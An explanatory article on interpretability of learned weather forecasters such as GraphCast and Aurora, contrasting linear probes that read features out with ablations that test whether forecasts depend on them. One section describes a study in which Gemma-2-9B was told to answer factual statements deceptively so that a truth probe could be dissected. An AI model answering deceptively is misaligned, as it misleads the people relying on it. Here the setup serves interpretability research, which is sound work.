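# Probing and ablation in learned weather forecasters: telling features that can be read out from features the forecast depends on

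## What learned weather forecasters compute and what their hidden states hold

A learned weather forecaster is a neural network that takes a description of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the description a few hours later. It learns its rules from decades of past weather, whereas a conventional forecasting system solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer. Between input and output, the network represents the atmosphere as long lists of numbers called hidden states, which nobody designed and which have no labels. Researchers can study hidden states with a probe, a simple readout trained to recover a known quantity from them, such as whether a tropical cyclone is present. They can also use ablation, which means removing something from the network while it runs and measuring how the forecast changes. A probe can establish that the hidden states contain some information,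 but researchers need ablation or a similar method to establish that the forecast depends on it.

GraphCast, the Google DeepMind model that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in *GraphCast* (2022), is convenient to study because it has only 36.7 million parameters (the numbers set by training) and its code and trained weights are public. It also beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 test targets. HRES, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs, was then the leading single forecast from a physics-based system.

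### ERA5, the six-hour step and the rollout

GraphCast is trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. Nobody has measurements of the whole atmosphere at every height, so weather centres estimate its state by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from a physical model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes this procedure for the centre's daily forecasts. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of it to the past. ERA5 is therefore partly the product of a model, and an experimenter who scores a forecast against it is treating a blend of observations and model output as the truth. The first data from its successor, ERA6, are expected towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

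One state of the weather, in the form GraphCast uses, covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has five surface variables, such as temperature at two metres, and six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels (meteorologists label heights by their pressure). That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million in all. GraphCast takes two such states, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

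$$\hat X^{t+1} = \mathrm{GraphCast}(X^t, X^{t-1})$$

Lam and colleagues found that two input states worked better than one, and that a third did not help enough to justify the memory. For a longer forecast, the model takes its own output as input, a process called a rollout. The second step is $\mathrm{GraphCast}(\hat X^{t+1}, X^t)$, the third uses two predicted states, and forty steps make ten days. In an ablation, any change at one step enters the inputs of the next, so the damage to the forecast at day five combines the direct effect of the removal with effects carried forward over twenty steps.

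### Inside GraphCast

The network's encoder moves the data from the latitude-longitude grid onto an internal mesh, its processor does most of the computation there, and its decoder moves the result back to the grid. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026) describes this structure as common to such models, including ones whose internals otherwise differ a good deal.

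The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Six rounds of splitting each triangle into four give 40,962 nodes spread almost evenly over the globe. The encoder computes a hidden state of 512 numbers for each node from nearby grid points, about 40 on average. Each grid point has 474 input numbers. These are its weather at both input times and some values the model doesn't predict, including incoming sunlight, the time of day, the time of year, latitude, longitude and whether the point is land or sea. Each node's 512 numbers therefore summarize nearly 19,000 input numbers on average.

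The processor then runs 16 rounds of message passing. In each round, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes a message for every edge between two nodes, from the edge's own hidden state and the states of the nodes at its ends. Every node adds up its incoming messages, and a second MLP turns the sum, together with the node's present state, into an update. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, write the rule for node $i$ after layer $l$ as

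$$v_i^{(l+1)} = v_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{node}}\Big(v_i^{(l)},\ \sum_{s \to i} \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{edge}}\big(e_{s \to i}^{(l)}, v_s^{(l)}, v_i^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

where $v$ is a node's hidden state, $e$ an edge's, and the sum runs over all nodes $s$ that send to $i$. Each of the 16 layers has its own weights.

The first plus sign means that each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The state after the last layer is therefore the encoder's output plus 16 updates, a running total that every layer reads from and writes to. In language models, researchers call this running total the residual stream, and MacMillan and Ouellette treat GraphCast's node states as its closest counterpart. Whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. This makes it easier for researchers to intervene between two layers, but it also means that information can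 remain in the final state without any layer having used it.

In GraphCast, information held at one node can affect the forecast on the other side of the world within a single six-hour step, because the network combines the edges of its finest mesh with those of all the coarser meshes. The longest edges span about 7,000 km. Neighbouring nodes on the finest mesh are roughly 110 km apart, so 16 rounds of message passing along those edges alone could carry information less than 2,000 km. Nodes that belong to the coarse meshes have more and longer connections than the others and act as hubs.

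After the last round, the decoder computes the forecast at each grid point from the three mesh nodes around it. Its output is a correction, which the model adds to the current state:

$$\hat X^{t+1} = X^t + \hat Y^t$$

Deleting a feature from the mesh nodes' hidden states does not guarantee that it has gone from the model, because information can also reach the output by other routes. The current weather $X^t$ goes straight into the sum above. The decoder also uses a 512-number state that the encoder made for each grid point and that never passes through the processor. The 327,660 edges, eight times as many as there are nodes, also carry hidden states from round to round. MacMillan and Ouellette study only the nodes, partly because storing the edge states would take about ten times the space, and they say that a fuller account would include the edges.

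### How Aurora differs

Aurora is a much larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, first trained it on over a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to separate tasks such as forecasting air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. It too has an encoder, a processor and a decoder, and feeds its forecasts back in as inputs, but it has no mesh. The encoder divides the map into square patches and compresses the pressure levels into a few internal ones. The processor is a Swin Transformer, which uses attention to update each patch with a weighted mixture of other patches' states. The network computes the weights from those states. To limit computation, each patch attends only to others in the same local window. The settings in *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather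 Foundation Models* (2025) are patches of four by four grid points, four internal levels, and windows of two levels by six patches by twelve. On a quarter-degree grid, each window spans only 6 degrees by 12. The processor has a U shape, with stages that work on coarser versions of the map, which lets information travel further.

Two of these differences affect probing. A GraphCast node has one vector of 512 numbers for the whole column of air above it, whereas Aurora has a separate vector for each internal level. Swin models also normally use the relative positions of patches when computing attention. According to *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), Aurora instead relies on an encoding of absolute position that the encoder adds to the hidden state. A probe on Aurora that seems to detect monsoon rain may therefore only be detecting that a patch is in India.

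### Decodable and load-bearing

The hidden state at one location after one layer, written $h$, is a list of numbers (512 in GraphCast), or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a vector $u$ of length one, which gives each number a fixed weight, and the product $u \cdot h$ measures how far the state extends along that direction. A feature is a property of the atmosphere, or of the model's own grid, that the hidden state represents, usually along one direction. The idea that networks store properties this way, called the linear representation hypothesis, is a working assumption that has not been established for weather models. Single entries are poor candidates for features. For example, Tempest and colleagues found that entry 360 contributes strongly to a pattern that follows low-pressure troughs over the northern mid-latitudes, but the same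 entry is often strongly active over most of Africa.

A linear probe is a regression on frozen hidden states. For a quantity such as humidity, the researcher fits $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state. For a yes-or-no property, the researcher passes the same expression through a logistic function to get a probability. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the forecaster. A property is *decodable* if a simple readout like this predicts it from the hidden state on dates not used in fitting.

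Ablation requires a measure of the forecast, $M$, say the error in some variable. The damage from removing feature $f$ is

$$\Delta_M(f) = M(\text{forecast without } f) - M(\text{intact forecast})$$

Removing any feature is likely to do some damage, because the later layers then receive states unlike any in training. Experimenters therefore need to compare the effect of removing $f$ with the effect of removing a matched control $c$ in the same way. The control is a feature or direction that resembles $f$ in size, frequency or coverage but not in content. Feature $f$ is *load-bearing* for $M$ if $\Delta_M(f)$ is larger in magnitude than $\Delta_M(c)$.

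The claim "GraphCast uses feature $f$" is incomplete without "for $M$", and specifying $M$ means naming an output variable, a region and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). A feature can be essential to forecasting wind speed near a hurricane two days ahead and irrelevant to forecasting temperature over Europe six days ahead.

GraphCast has no sea-ice variable in its input or output, yet MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature in its hidden states whose activity follows the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, and another that does the same for the Antarctic. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from the weather, but note that they have demonstrated only a correlation. The features might instead reflect the time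 of year and latitude, which are both inputs to GraphCast and together are good predictors of where the ice is. In either case, ice extent looks decodable, but this result doesn't show whether any forecast would get worse without that information.

### Measures of a forecast

The standard measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(\hat x_i - x_i)^2}$$

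Here $\hat x_i$ is the forecast at grid point $i$, $x_i$ is the ERA5 value, and $a_i$ is a weight for the area of the grid cell, which shrinks towards the poles. Lower scores are better. Forecasters most often use this score for z500, the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by mass. (Datasets store it as geopotential, which is height times gravity.) The hills and valleys of this 500 hPa surface trace the large highs and lows that steer the weather outside the tropics. Lam and colleagues use z500 as their headline field.

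The natural variable for a tropical cyclone is mean sea-level pressure (MSLP). Its lowest value marks the storm's centre, and a lower minimum means a stronger storm.

A large error in one storm can barely change a global score. A cyclone 500 km in radius covers about 0.15% of the earth's surface. If the z500 error inside it starts at the global average, and an ablation doubles it there and changes nothing elsewhere, global RMSE rises by about 0.2%, which an experimenter might easily mistake for noise. The same ablation could cause a large error in minimum MSLP, which is measured at the storm itself. A null result on global z500 is therefore weak evidence that a cyclone feature does nothing.

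### Why the difference matters in practice

Weather services now use these models operationally. In December 2025, the US agency NOAA launched AIGFS, a global forecaster whose first version it built on GraphCast. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* describes AIGFS as producing 16-day forecasts four times a day, alongside a 31-member ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes) fine-tuned from GraphCast's original weights. ECMWF's operational medium-range system includes a learned ensemble called AIFS-ENS, and *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, December 2026) reported that the centre had begun experimental runs of a version that forecasts six weeks ahead.

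The networks that researchers have analyzed differ somewhat from those in operational use. MacMillan and Ouellette studied the full GraphCast, with 37 levels, and Tempest and colleagues studied a small version with a one-degree grid and 10,242 mesh nodes. The operational AIGFS has 13 levels and weights that NOAA retrained on its own analyses. A direction that the forecast depends on in one network may not exist in another, so findings from the research networks would have to be checked in AIGFS.

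A forecaster with good average scores may still do poorly in rare weather. NOAA found that early versions of GraphCast tuned on its data predicted the tracks of Atlantic cyclones better than GFS, its physics-based model, but made the storms too weak. This was partly due to the training objective. Squared error at each grid point counts a slightly misplaced storm as two errors, one where the storm should have been and one where it was predicted, so a model can lower its expected error by predicting a weaker storm. The developers changed the objective for AIGFS, and NOAA's *Change Log* now rates that model's hurricane intensity as comparable to that of GFS.

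That fault was visible in forecasts of storms that had already happened. It would be worse if a model forecast ordinary storms correctly using a rule that fails on extraordinary ones. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this worry about their own cyclone feature, a direction that activates around hurricanes but might only mark places where the air's rotation passes some threshold. A probe could score well whether the feature represents cyclones or only that threshold.

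## Why a feature that can be read out may play no part in the forecast

A probe's score is weak evidence that the forecast uses a feature, because the score does not depend on the layers after the one being probed. The layers up to that point turn the weather into a hidden state $h$, and the later layers turn $h$ into a forecast $g(h)$. A researcher fits the probe using only $h$ and the true values of some quantity, so the score would be the same even if the later layers multiplied everything by zero. Ablation does involve $g$, because the researcher changes $h$ and runs the later layers again.

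Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, came close to swapping $g$ while keeping $h$ fixed. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. ($R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variance that the readout accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) Then they took the hidden state for one situation $s$ and overwrote its component along the energy direction $u$ with the value from a donor situation $s'$:

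$$h' = h(s) + u\,\big(u \cdot h(s') - u \cdot h(s)\big)$$

If the network used energy, its prediction should have shifted in step with the donor's energy. The correlation was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than the same edit along a random direction. Liao and Cao then kept the same hidden layer and energy direction but measured a different output, how far the pendulum would swing before turning back. The same edit now gave a correlation of +0.97.

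The network did not need the pendulum's energy for its original task, since the next angle and speed follow directly from the current ones. GraphCast has the same kind of task, although the atmosphere is far more complicated than a pendulum and the model's inputs describe it far less completely. Liao and Cao point out that any such test can miss a quantity the network uses, because the network may hold several copies of it and overwriting one leaves the others intact.

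### Quantities that follow from the inputs

Suppose a researcher probes GraphCast for wind speed. The inputs include the eastward and northward wind, and speed is a simple function of the two. Even an encoder with random weights would produce hundreds of nonlinear mixtures of its inputs, and a linear probe can often estimate speed well from them. A high score would then reflect the inputs and the width of the layer rather than anything GraphCast learned.

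Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied networks that take in the velocity of a simulated two-dimensional fluid. In an untrained network, one direction in the hidden state had a correlation of 0.948 with the fluid's energy, because energy is half the mean square of the input velocity. A network that Modgil trained on invented, unphysical dynamics also gave better readouts of enstrophy, a measure of the total spin in the fluid, than one trained on the real fluid equations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a toy problem, random features were as decodable as trained ones once the layer was wide enough.

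MacMillan and Ouellette ran this check on GraphCast by training a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a copy with random weights. The resulting features also rose and fell with the time of day and the season. The trained model's features appeared much more closely related to atmospheric phenomena, whereas the random model's features mostly marked particular regions of the globe. Training therefore adds something, but a seasonal cycle alone is poor evidence that a feature comes from training. This weakens the case for the sea-ice features, which rests largely on such a cycle.

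Training only partly removes information that the task doesn't need. In image classifiers, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training made irrelevant features harder to decode than they were in an untrained network, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the scores fell to between 61% and 63%.

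Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this useless information. GraphCast compresses its inputs heavily at each node, which should make it drop some of the information it doesn't need. This is a reason to expect fewer unused features than in a network that compresses less, but any particular feature could still be unused.

### Quantities that travel with something the forecast uses

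Weather variables rarely change alone. A tropical cyclone brings low pressure, spinning winds and heavy rain to the same place, so if a network represents any one of these, a probe can partly recover the others from it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones. In their main analysis, the feature that best matched the storms' positions also followed their pressure patterns, with a typical rank correlation of 0.64. They call such features readouts. The term fits because matching can't show which attributes the forecast uses and which merely accompany them.

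A made-up example with two variables shows how far a probe can mislead. Let $p$ be the pressure anomaly at a mesh node (the departure from the usual pressure there) and $v$ the vorticity (how fast the air is spinning), both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. In the Northern Hemisphere, air spins anticlockwise around lows, which counts as positive vorticity, so $p$ and $v$ are negatively correlated. Suppose the correlation is −0.8, the later layers use only $p$, and the forecast is $g = p$.

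Imagine first that the network stores only pressure, so that $h = (p, 0)$. The best linear estimate of vorticity is $\hat v = -0.8\,p$. It leaves a variance of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ unexplained, so the probe scores $R^2 = 0.64$, and a researcher would probably report that the state encodes vorticity fairly well. The probe's direction $u$ lies along the pressure axis, because there is nothing else to use. Projecting it out gives

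$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u = (0, 0)$$

The network now forecasts average pressure everywhere, every day, with an RMSE of one standard deviation. The experiment seems to show that the forecast depends on vorticity, which the network never stored separately.

Now let the network store both variables on separate axes, so that $h = (p, v)$. The probe puts all its weight on the second axis and scores a perfect 1.0. Projecting out that axis leaves $(p, 0)$, and the forecast doesn't change at all. The state with the better probe score is the one where removal does nothing. (Vorticity is still decodable at 0.64 after the projection, because $p$ predicts it. Concept erasure, which removes everything a linear readout could use, would also strip from $p$ the part that $v$ predicts, and so would damage the forecast.)

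In practice, researchers often add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, and when variables correlate, the penalty tilts the probe's direction. With both variables stored, minimizing the mean squared error plus $0.3\,\lVert w \rVert^2$ gives weights proportional to $(-0.24,\ 0.66)$, about 20 degrees away from the vorticity axis. The probe still scores 0.95, but projecting out this tilted direction also removes some of the pressure information and gives the forecast an error of 0.42 standard deviations. A researcher who didn't know $g$ would see a high probe score and then substantial damage to the forecast, and would very likely conclude, wrongly, that the forecast uses vorticity.

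Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the tilt can arise without any such penalty. A max-margin probe places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions on the data, it puts weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues then tested removal on classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeatedly projecting out the probe's direction reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

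### Leftovers and ignored directions

Each layer of GraphCast adds its output to the hidden state, so information can remain there after the last layer that uses it. Suppose that layer 4 uses temperature contrasts to locate the fronts, and that every later layer uses only the fronts. The contrasts remain in the state, so a probe at layer 12 would detect them. Removing them at layer 12 would not harm the forecast, although removing them before layer 4 might ruin it. If removing a feature at one layer has no effect, this is therefore evidence only that the layers after it don't depend on that feature.

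Information can also lie along a direction that the later layers ignore. Each MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights. If $W$ is the part of that matrix that acts on the node's state, and $Wu = 0$ for some direction $u$, then

$$W(h + a u) = W h$$

for any number $a$, and nothing stored along $u$ can affect that MLP. To be completely idle, $u$ would have to drop out of every later MLP that takes in the node's state, and out of the decoder too. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained network. More often $Wu$ will be small, and so will the effect of removal.

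Information can reach a model's output without affecting the result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model must choose between two labels, and its hidden state contains the correct label, $Z$, which is 0 or 1. The model's scores for the two labels are $0$ and $Z - 2$. $Z$ can be calculated exactly from the second score, but that score is always negative, so the model always picks the first label. Similarly, a forecast measure with a threshold, such as whether the model predicts a hurricane, may stay the same even when a feature affects the forecast.

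In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of sensitivity through the training of two Pythia language models. For each concept, they measured how much of the gradient of the training loss fell along the probe's directions, compared with those of a control probe trained on random labels. For parts of speech, this measure peaked early and then declined, while the probe's score stayed high. The measure remained above the control, so the loss was still sensitive to those directions, though less than at the peak.

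### Amnesic probing

Researchers have tested these possibilities most directly in language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a network that predicts words from their context. They took six grammatical properties that linear probes could decode from its final layer and removed each in turn. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT's output layer could still predict words.

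The study also included two controls. The first removed an equal number of random directions. The second gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer, to test whether the missing property accounted for the loss. The intact network predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
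|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries far better than guessing would, yet removing the information about those boundaries did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant relation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property harmed performance, though six is a small sample.

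In this test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. This information therefore helped slightly when the word was hidden but not when it was visible. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would make the information in the final layer a leftover. With the word hidden, removal did the most harm in the middle layers, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

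Part-of-speech information can also be decoded at layers where removing it does little harm. With the word visible, probes could decode the coarse categories with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did by far the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment with a more precise method of removal and again found only mild effects until layer 8 and the largest at layer 11. The model may still have used the information in the early layers, because when Elazar and colleagues removed it from any of the first seven, later layers largely rebuilt it, and probe accuracy there fell by only 6 to 13 points. GraphCast could also rebuild a deleted feature, from neighbouring nodes or from the edges' hidden states.

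The large drops in the table are less trustworthy than the null results. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to project out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test for three of the properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per category. Word accuracy fell to 79% for grammatical relations and 65% for fine parts of speech, while random removal left it at about 94%. BERT seems to depend on grammatical information, but much less than the 2020 figures suggest.

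Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't rerun the phrase-boundary experiment because the data were unavailable. This criticism probably doesn't undermine its result, since removing too much would exaggerate the damage, and there was none. But the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so BERT could still hold the boundaries in some nonlinear form.

### A truth probe taken apart

A direction can affect a network's output even when many of the features that make it up do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues showed this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

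Researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking used the alignment $|w \cdot d_i|$ between the probe's weights $w$ and the feature's direction $d_i$. The other used the gradient, which is how much a slight change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The rankings overlapped little, with only 2 features in the top 16 of both and only 22 in the top 200 of both.

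Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state, $\tilde h = h - \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the removals had not simply broken it. The features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did, but they affected the model's answer less.

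The title overstates the results. When Tiwari and colleagues projected out the whole probe direction, 18% of answers flipped, so in this case the answers did depend on the decodable direction. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the important features, but selecting features by both weight and activity flipped nearly 18% of answers with only 16 features. "Truth" is also a doubtful name for what the shared features contribute, because 86 of the 90 flips in one test went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell. These results all come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

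*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a clearer negative result in networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Many puzzle properties could be linearly decoded from the networks, but removing them had weak effects, often comparable to those of random controls.

A weather model, like a language or puzzle model, can contain a decodable feature that it doesn't use, but we can't infer from these experiments how often this happens in weather models. The networks tested needed some decodable features, such as parts of speech, but not others, such as phrase boundaries. GraphCast's forecast may therefore depend on a feature with a high probe score, or it may not.

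### Features that matter but match no known quantity

The forecast can also depend on features that a meteorologist would not recognize, because training rewards GraphCast for accurate forecasts regardless of what its internal variables represent. A useful direction might encode an odd mix of humidity and terrain, or mark which nodes are hubs in the mesh. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, found a GraphCast feature that stays at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather and has no evident physical meaning, yet removing it makes the global forecast worse. Probing only for a list of meteorological quantities would have missed this feature.

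*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that damage after ablation establishes that a component is necessary but doesn't identify the information it carries. In the two-variable example, removing the "vorticity" direction ruined the forecast even when the state held only pressure. The forecast did depend on that direction, but the direction was mislabeled, because the information it carried was pressure.

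## Choosing the layer and the unit to test

An experimenter who wants to remove something from a forecaster has to decide where in the network to intervene and what to remove. GraphCast has 17 places to intervene: the encoder's output and the state after each of the 16 layers. The experimenter can remove a channel, which is a single entry of the hidden state; a direction, which combines many entries; a block of channels, which is a set of entries removed together; or a module, which is a component of the network such as the MLP that updates the nodes in layer 8. Removing a module stops a computation, whereas removing any of the others deletes stored information.

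### Channels and directions

Channels are the easiest unit to remove because nobody has to find them first, but a single channel, like entry 360, can take part in several patterns. Tempest and colleagues found such overlaps with an open-source tool for exploring GraphCast's hidden states. The user picks a circular region of interest, and the tool maps the channels most active there and runs a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the region's states vary most. For a region around a trough over North America in March 2016, the first component was a dipole, negative to the west of each trough and positive to the east. Channel 464 contributed most to it. For a region around the Sahel, the first component followed humidity near the ground, and channel 464 was among the top six contributors on both dates they examined. An experimenter who deleted channel 464 would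 disturb both patterns and could not tell which disturbance had harmed the forecast.

Testing a direction can avoid this problem if the experimenter has the right one. The tool finds candidates quickly, but it ranks them by how much they vary, and a direction can vary a lot without affecting the forecast. The results also depend on the region and the date. On a day in June 2017, the dipole tilted the other way and the alternating pattern around the hemisphere was weaker. Tempest and colleagues present the tool as a source of hypotheses and did not run any ablations.

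### Why a direction belongs to one layer

If a probe finds a humidity direction at layer 12 of GraphCast, removing the same direction at layer 4 probably wouldn't work, because the model may represent humidity differently there. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) followed individual channels through GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a smaller transformer that forecasts 24 hours at a time. The global map of a channel's values often changed abruptly with depth. Some channels changed completely, while others changed slowly. This is representational drift, a term that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* for language models whose layers represent the same feature in different ways.

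The training objective doesn't favour keeping humidity in the same channels throughout the network, so its representation can drift even though each layer only adds to the hidden state.

To correct for drift, Beylich and colleagues adapted a method from Belrose's group and trained a translator for each depth. A translator is an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift):

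$$\tilde X_F = W_i \tilde X_i + b_i$$

Here $\tilde X_i$ is the hidden state after layer $i$, and $\tilde X_F$ is an estimate of the state after the last layer, the form the decoder takes as input. The matrix $W_i$ changes the coordinates. The shift $b_i$ is needed because the layers' updates don't average to zero, so their running total drifts from the origin. Each translator uses the same $W_i$ and $b_i$ everywhere on the globe. For GraphCast, the researchers ran six-hour forecasts throughout 2020 and fitted the translators on 1,170 of them, minimizing the squared difference between the estimate and the actual state after the last layer.

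The processors in Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution and the number of channels between stages, so each translator works only within a stage. The network's own resampling steps and skip connections (shortcuts that carry an early state directly to a later stage) handle the transitions between stages. A state from the middle of Aurora therefore passes through three translators in turn. A single translator from the middle to the end gave worse results.

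A translator can carry a direction from one layer to another, but reading and editing require different calculations. If $w$ is a probe's direction at the final layer, then

$$w \cdot (W_i x + b_i) = (W_i^{\top} w) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

so the matching direction for reading at layer $i$ is $W_i^{\top} w$. Adding a vector $d$ at layer $i$, on the other hand, changes the translated state by $W_i d$. To shift the final state along $w$, the experimenter therefore needs $d = W_i^{-1} w$. In two dimensions, take

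$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 0)$$

The reading direction is $(1, 0.5)$ and the editing direction is $(1, 0)$, about 27 degrees apart. The two agree for every $w$ only if $W$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling. The editing direction is also only a guess, because $W_i$ is a regression fitted to unedited states and the real layers may respond differently to an edit. It is safer to fit a new probe at every layer where the experimenter plans to intervene.

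How much of the drift is a mere change of coordinates? Beylich and colleagues computed the covariance matrix $C_i$ of the channels at each depth, which records how strongly each pair of channels varies together over the year, averaged over the globe. They then compared depths with

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle C_i, C_j \rangle_F}{\lVert C_i \rVert_F \, \lVert C_j \rVert_F}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, and it equals 1 if they have the same pattern. For GraphCast's raw states, the similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, it fell gradually within a stage and was low or negligible between most stages. The first and last stages were more similar because skip connections join them. After translation, similarity across depth was much higher in all three models. Aurora's coarser stages aligned nearly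 as well as GraphCast's layers, but ArchesWeather's alignment remained considerably weaker.

Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift is a change of coordinates. That is plausible, but the test is lenient. As they acknowledge, a few high-variance directions can dominate it. Take two uncorrelated channels with variances of 100 and 1. If the second channel's variance fell to zero at a later layer, the similarity would still be 0.99995, even if that channel carried all the model's information about some rare kind of storm. The translators are also trained to match the final state, so some of the added similarity comes from the fitting.

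The same problem affects one of the tool's more striking results. Tempest and colleagues found that channel maps from layer 4 differed very little from those at layer 16. But they had applied a translator to the layer-4 states, so they were comparing the final state with a linear prediction of it. The broad trough pattern was available by layer 4, but the comparison doesn't show that it was already in those channels.

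In language models, neighbouring layers are fairly interchangeable. When Belrose and colleagues applied translators from one layer of Pythia 12B to another, they usually lost little accuracy if the layers were close. The loss was greater where the layers' covariances were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). If weather models are similar, a direction from layer 8 may be roughly right at layer 9 but badly wrong at layer 15.

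Using a direction from one model in another is riskier still, even if the two models organize the weather in much the same way. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that different forecasters represent the atmosphere similarly. Preliminary figures in Craig and colleagues' slides measure whether two models place the same pairs of states close together. Versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 against each other, while GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.8 at a tropical location and 0.5 at a mid-latitude one in winter. But this measure uses only the similarities between states within each model, which don't change when all of a model's states are rotated together, so two models could score a perfect 1 and still store humidity along unrelated directions.

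### What each layer adds to the forecast

Once a translator has put an intermediate state into the final form, the model's own decoder can turn it into a weather map. Beylich and colleagues call this intermediate decoding. They scored the maps from each depth against persistence, the forecast that the weather will not change:

$$\mathrm{RE}_i = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat X_i^{t+1},\, X^{t+1})}{\mathrm{MSE}(X^t,\, X^{t+1})}$$

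where MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat X_i^{t+1}$ is the map decoded after layer $i$. A score of 1 is no better than persistence.

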